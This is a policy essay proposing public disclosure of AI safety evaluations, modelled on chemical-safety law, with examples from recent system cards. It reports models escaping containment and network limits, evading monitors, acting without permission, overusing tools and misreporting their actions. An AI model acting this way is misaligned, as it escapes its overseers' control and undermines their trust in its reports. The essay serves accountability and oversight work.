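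xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act in a similar dispute, but the state replaced the law before the courts could rule. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

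## The rule applied to an AI safety evaluation report

California, New York and Illinois let AI developers summarize their safety tests and redact trade secrets from the summaries. A rule modeled on TSCA would make the tests themselves public, and a developer could no longer withhold a result just because it had commercial value. Several people and organizations have proposed partial steps toward such a rule.

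### Existing proposals

The proposal closest to TSCA's exclusion is in Julius Hattingh's *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), which discusses AI bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, drafted a clause that would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the developer's measures against them. The developer could still redact information on other grounds, such as national security.

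Hattingh also wanted developers to send their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing from the developer. He pointed out that federal law on hazardous chemicals already allows the government to contest confidentiality claims and members of the public to petition for a challenge.

Hattingh's clause is weaker than TSCA's in two ways. For each redaction, someone would have to decide whether the public needs the information, and the developer would decide first. EPA does not have to make that decision about a table from a health study. The clause would also apply only to what a developer had chosen to put in its safety protocol, and Hattingh accepted that developers would keep considerable freedom over that choice.

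Hattingh thought states should act early because the Constitution bans taking property without compensation. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products to reduce health risks. According to Hattingh, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because the law had traditionally allowed it, although nobody had explicitly promised it. AI developers might make the same argument after a few years under laws that let them redact trade secrets. But Hattingh overstates *Monsanto* when he writes that the Supreme Court struck down part of the pesticide law. The Court held that disclosing some of the data could be a taking, for which Monsanto would have to seek compensation.

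Other proposals would leave trade secrets protected. Anthropic has suggested that developers publish a summary of their tests and results with each new model, but be allowed to redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would seriously compromise security. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress to require testing and to have an independent evaluator review the findings. Representative Don Beyer, who sponsored a transparency bill, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that he wanted some insight into how companies test their models without making them give away their "secret sauce".

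The draft rule below combines section 14 of TSCA with Hattingh's two changes. It is an illustration, and no legislature has it before it.

### A draft rule in plain words

- A safety evaluation is any test of whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, behaves as intended or resists misuse. It includes the information underlying the test and the identity of the organization that ran it.
- Before a large developer releases a model, it must send the regulator a list of all the safety evaluations it ran on that model and full reports of those it relied on. The regulator can demand the rest.
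- A developer must notify the regulator immediately, and submit the evaluation, if the results reasonably support the conclusion that a model presents a substantial risk. It must do the same if it cancels or delays a release because of a safety evaluation.
- A developer cannot keep any part of a submitted evaluation confidential for business reasons, except information that discloses how it trained the model or the proportions of its training data.
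- The regulator may separately withhold details that would materially help someone cause serious harm, and test questions that are still in use.
- The developer must submit a full copy, a public copy and a reason for each redaction. The regulator must review every redaction within 90 days, and anyone can petition it to review one again.
- The regulator must publish the public copy when the developer releases the model, or within 30 days of a risk notice. It must provide other unprotected information on request.

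The definition is as broad as TSCA's, but EPA receives toxicity studies, which are separate projects with final reports. AI developers run automated tests repeatedly while they train a model, so a duty to submit every result could overwhelm the regulator with data about versions that existed for only a day. The list of evaluations, an idea borrowed from section 8(d) of TSCA, would let the regulator choose what to read. It would also make it harder for a developer to report only the tests with good results.

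The draft requires publication, whereas TSCA generally only permits it. If people had to request AI evaluations and wait as long as the groups that asked for Inhance's test results, the model might be outdated by the time they got an answer. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only a few weeks after its previous flagship models. Even a 90-day review would be slow at that pace, so under the draft the regulator publishes the redacted copy first and restores any wrongly redacted passages later.

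The public would therefore at first see only what the developer had left in. A developer that blacked out a bad score could hide it for the three months in which people were most interested in the model. Under its 2023 regulations, EPA pauses its review of a new chemical if the public copy is inadequate. An AI regulator could use the same remedy only if developers needed its approval before release, which the draft does not require. A fine for baseless redactions would be a weaker substitute.

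### Claude Opus 5.5, item by item

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of its ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, its willingness to assist with harmful requests, and its behavior as an agent. The table applies the draft rule to ten kinds of information that such an evaluation can contain, much as EPA's categories divided the water-flea report.

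| Item | TSCA counterpart | Result under the draft rule | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold findings | The toxicologist's conclusions | Public | Developers set their own thresholds. |
| Scores | Number of animals harmed at each dose | Public | It holds well. |
| Number of runs | Number of animals tested | Public | It holds well. |
| How hard testers tried to draw out a capability | Doses and test conditions | Public, except techniques that would help misusers | There is no highest dose at which testers can stop. |
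| Test questions | Test protocol | Withheld while in use, then public unless dangerous | Publishing a protocol does not change how the next rat reacts. |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | Records for each animal | Public, with dangerous passages removed | Animal records contain no instructions for causing harm. |
| Evaluator names | Laboratory names | Public for organizations, but not for individual staff | TSCA lets a company hide the name of its own laboratory. |
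| Training methods | Manufacturing process | Protected | Training can affect whether the test is valid. |
| Data mix | Proportions of a mixture | Protected | Training data are more like raw materials than ingredients. |
| Safeguard design | None | General description and test results public, details withheld if they would help attackers | TSCA has no security ground for withholding a study. |

#### Findings and scores

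Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), but not novel ones (CB-2). It explains in the system card that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the CB-2 threshold.

Under the draft, Anthropic would have to publish the scores behind this finding, and readers could judge whether the weaknesses were serious enough to support it. The regulator might still withhold an exact description of the weaknesses, because someone planning misuse could learn from it what other help to look for. Readers would also need Anthropic's definition of CB-2, because two AI developers can set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, whereas the death of half the animals in a test means the same thing whichever company reports it.

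The number of runs matters most when a developer reports a comparison. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in one test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around the limits that contain it about 85% less often than two earlier models. Anthropic described every attempt as low severity and said the model had reported each one itself. A fall from 20 attempts to 3 would be an 85% reduction whether the testers had run the model 100 times or 10,000 times, but 3 attempts in 100 runs would be much more dangerous than 3 in 10,000. These counts are "underlying information" in the same sense as the number of animals in a rat study.

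Developers have sometimes described a test without giving its result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator thezvi complained that Google did this often in its report on Gemini 3 Pro and that Anthropic did it several times in its much longer report on Opus 4.5. The draft would require developers to give the result of any evaluation they relied on, unless it was dangerous to publish.

#### What the testers tested, and how hard they tried

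A toxicologist has to state the purity of the sample, because the pure compound and the product on sale may have different effects. Similarly, AI evaluations need to state which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only variant" with reduced safety training. It also ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A reader who did not know about the missing safeguards might assume the product refuses at the same rate.

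"Elicitation" means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or more carefully written instructions. If a model does badly on a test, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have stopped too soon. Toxicologists can raise the dose until the animals show an effect or until a higher dose would be pointless, but AI testers have no comparable end point, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. A reader therefore needs to know how much time, computing power and expertise the testers had.

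METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published this kind of information about its own test of Opus 5.5 (METR 2026). It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks related to the model's ability to speed up AI research. METR did not try to verify whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Readers can see from these details that the test supports only limited conclusions.

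METR also disclosed that Anthropic did not pay it and that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. The draft rule would make such facts public in every case. It departs from TSCA here because readers need to know when a developer has evaluated its own model.

#### Training methods and data

TSCA's protection for manufacturing processes fits the secrets that AI developers most want to keep, such as the steps they use to train a model and the order of those steps. But readers of a safety evaluation need some of these details to interpret the results. If a developer trained a model on questions like those in a test, a high score may reflect that training rather than general ability. If it trained the model to behave well in situations that resemble tests, the model may not behave as well in ordinary use.

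The impurities in the water-flea example raised a similar problem. For AI, the regulator could require a short statement of whether the training data included the test questions or close imitations of them. The statement would reveal little about the rest of the training.

Developers could also argue that scores disclose their training methods, as companies argued about chemical names. An expert who saw a sudden jump in scores on one kind of task might guess that the developer had trained the model for it. If the regulator protected only explicit process information, as EPA proposed for chemical names in 2010, developers could hide very few scores. But the rule would require little disclosure if the regulator also protected anything from which an expert could guess at the training.

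The second limit is harder to apply to AI. The proportions of a cleaning fluid describe the finished product, while training data are used to make the model and are not simply ingredients of it. The data mix is closer to a list of raw materials, which the limit on process information would probably cover anyway.

#### Safeguards

Developers already describe their safeguards in general terms. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse harmful cyber requests, screens conversations with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content) and looks for abuse afterwards. Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model. The draft would also make public the test results for these protections, such as how often a classifier missed a dangerous request, but the regulator could withhold the wording of the requests that got past it.

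#### OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is a short summary that refers readers to a full system card. It includes important bad news, since OpenAI found that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

Most of the overview compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The overview does not give the number of flags for either model. Like the European summaries of the Pigment Violet 29 studies, it reports the company's conclusions without the data readers would need to check them.

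According to the dated list of changes in its full card, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, on September 22 because it had configured the earlier evaluations wrongly. Outside researchers might want the data too, since the settings and individual results would let them find some mistakes of this kind that they couldn't find from a final score alone.

### A model that OpenAI tested and shelved

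OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal safety tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* retells the Journal's report and says that in the tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and communicating with users.

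The public learned this because OpenAI spoke to a newspaper. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report did not identify them. Nobody outside the company could tell how much worse the results were, or whether the version people were already using had the same problems to a lesser extent.

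A rule that covered only released models would not apply to these tests, because OpenAI canceled the release. It would exclude every model that a developer held back for safety reasons, so researchers who relied on the published evaluations would underestimate how often models fail. Another developer using similar training methods might not learn of the problem until its own model had it.

A rule that copied TSCA's wording would also fail to cover the tests. Filing a substantial risk notice does not by itself meet either condition for disclosing a study under section 14(b)(2). A company could be required to tell EPA about a dangerous compound that had never left its laboratory and still keep the study confidential. GPT-6.1 Astra was in a similar position. The draft therefore removes business confidentiality from every evaluation a developer has to submit, whether or not the developer releases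 the model.

OpenAI might dispute that the results showed a "substantial risk" by calling them defects in a product that was not ready. But GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor, had already reached the Critical cyber level, and agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. A newer model that was more likely to exceed its instructions and less likely to report its actions accurately was therefore more concerning than it would have been a few years earlier. The draft avoids most of this argument by also requiring notice when a developer cancels a release because of a safety test. A developer could try to avoid that duty by giving a commercial reason for the cancellation, but it would still have to report a substantial risk.

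OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This requirement would cover a model that broke out of a test environment. It might not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported failures were mainly about permission and honesty.

Two other proposals would attach duties to the developer whether or not it releases a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, wants the federal government to receive regular information about models that developers use internally, but to keep it confidential. Under its proposal, officials might have learned about GPT-6.1 Astra in detail, but the public would have depended on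 the newspaper for information about the model.

The duty to report on unreleased models is the part of the draft most open to a challenge under *Monsanto*, because a developer that shelves a model gets nothing comparable to permission to sell a pesticide. The developer's claim would still be weak if publication revealed only that the model had ignored instructions, because a competitor cannot do much with that information and *Monsanto* does not require compensation for lost customers. The claim would be stronger if the report revealed a new testing method.

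### Incidents involving unnamed models

On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the agent to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. According to Mint, OpenAI described the agent as an internal research model and said it was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) noted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model had also accessed a database belonging to the Australian health system.

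"Internal research model" gives readers about as little information as "Optionally Substituted Aromatic Substance", the public name in BASF's 2009 notice. Readers cannot tell from it whether the same model was involved in both incidents, or whether OpenAI later released a version of any model involved. The statement about GPT-6.1 Astra rules out only that model.

Publishing an AI model's real name would help less than publishing a chemical's, though. A chemical's name describes its structure, but an AI developer can give an internal model any name it likes. The developer could therefore comply with a rule on names by disclosing a code word that nobody outside the company had heard.

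Readers need to know how the model is related to others. An AI regulator could assign each model in a report a number, like EPA's accession numbers, and require the developer to use it in all later reports about that model. A developer that later released the model, or one built from it, would have to publish the connection. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI was still refining the underlying model and that the work could shape later versions of GPT-6. Users of those versions would have reason to ask what had happened to the earlier faults.

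A developer may object that these connections could show competitors which of its research projects had succeeded. Hattingh notes that the fact that a company is pursuing a capability can itself be a trade secret. The number would protect that secret until release while still letting the public see that three incidents involved the same model. After release, the public's interest in the model's history is stronger, and competitors can study the product anyway.

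### Results that could help misusers

The most serious objection to publishing AI evaluations is that some could help people cause harm, whereas learning that a chemical is poisonous mostly helps people avoid it. An AI rule would therefore need a security exception, which Congress did not need for most toxicity studies.

The draft addresses this with a ground for withholding that is separate from trade secrecy, as Hattingh also proposed. Trade secrecy protects the company, so the company can give it up. But a recipe for a weapon endangers everyone else, so a developer should not be able to publish one even if it wants to. The new ground may also need to last longer, because a method may stay dangerous for decades, while a commercial secret may lose its value in a few years.

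Most important findings can be published without such details. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without saying which flaws it had found. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had refused malicious requests less often than the other models it tested. These statements might lead a few misusers to choose one model over another, but misusers can compare models for themselves, and the statements also let businesses and governments prepare.

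If testers found a way around a model's safeguards that still worked, the regulator could immediately publish that the safeguards had failed and how severely, but keep the method secret until the developer fixed the weakness. If the model had been shelved, nobody outside the company could use the method on it, so there would be less reason to wait unless a model already on sale had the same weakness.

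Developers might misuse the security ground for redaction. If they could no longer claim a score as a trade secret, they could say it was dangerous to disclose, and officials would be afraid to overrule them in case they were right. The draft therefore requires a reason for each redaction. A sensible regulator would also ask what harm the passage would help someone do that they couldn't do without it. Under that test, developers could redact the steps of an attack, but not an average score just because it was embarrassing.

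### Test questions that lose their value

Publishing a test's questions can also make the test less reliable. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so questions and answers posted online may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then score well from memory, even if the developer didn't intend it, and the regulator would have trouble telling whether the model had improved or was recalling the answers.

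The objection gives some reason to withhold the questions, but not the results. A developer can publish the score on each question, the subjects covered, the scoring method and a few sample questions without revealing the rest. Readers could then see whether the average score concealed a model's failure on one subject. The regulator would hold the full set of questions and could check whether they matched the developer's description.

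Publication also weakens some tests less than others. METR tested Opus 5.5 partly on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition for AI research and development. A model trained on accounts of past entries may have an advantage, but it still has to carry out the work. Publication weakens a multiple-choice question more because the model only has to reproduce a letter.

A developer could keep questions secret forever by saying it still used them, so the rule should end protection when the developer replaces a test or after a fixed period, perhaps two years. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026 and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card. Under the draft, OpenAI would have to publish any questions it had dropped, except those that were dangerous or that it had reused.

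Outside evaluators have another reason to keep their tests secret. An organization that spent a year writing a test may lose its investment if every developer can copy the questions. An AI rule could follow pesticide law by requiring developers to pay the test's author when they use a published test in a required evaluation, but this would not remove the questions from other models' training data.

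### Full publication or vetted reviewers

A government could give selected experts access to evaluations instead of publishing them. Anthropic has tried this voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and received a revised version on March 3. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of another Anthropic risk report. That section covers whether models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research.

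METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic evidence METR used. METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see.

Under this arrangement, reviewers can ask why the developer stopped a test or chose a particular threshold, whereas a toxicologist who downloads a study disclosed under TSCA has only what the laboratory wrote. Reviewers can also read material too dangerous to publish.

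But readers must trust the reviewers, and under voluntary arrangements the developer chooses them. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a network of independent institutes that would test models and publish the results, using their own computing power and stable funding. According to the proposal, METR gets computing credits from the companies it works with, and evaluators without such relationships often cannot get full access. This gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if it does not change what they write.

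Full publication lets anyone examine the report, including competitors and hostile critics whom neither the developer nor the government would have chosen as reviewers. These critics and competitors may be more willing than an invited reviewer to look for embarrassing errors. Readers can also disagree with each other in public using the same data.

Publishing most of the items in an AI evaluation is better than showing them only to vetted reviewers. The number of runs and the name of the organization that ran them, for example, are safe for anyone to read. Vetted access makes more sense for dangerous transcripts, unused test questions and the details of safeguards, because the practical alternative is that only the developer and the regulator see them.

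If a law used reviewers for that material, the regulator would have to choose them and guarantee them enough time. Reviewers should also be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's consent, though the regulator could remove dangerous details. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, which may have made it more accurate, but readers cannot compare the final text with the first draft.
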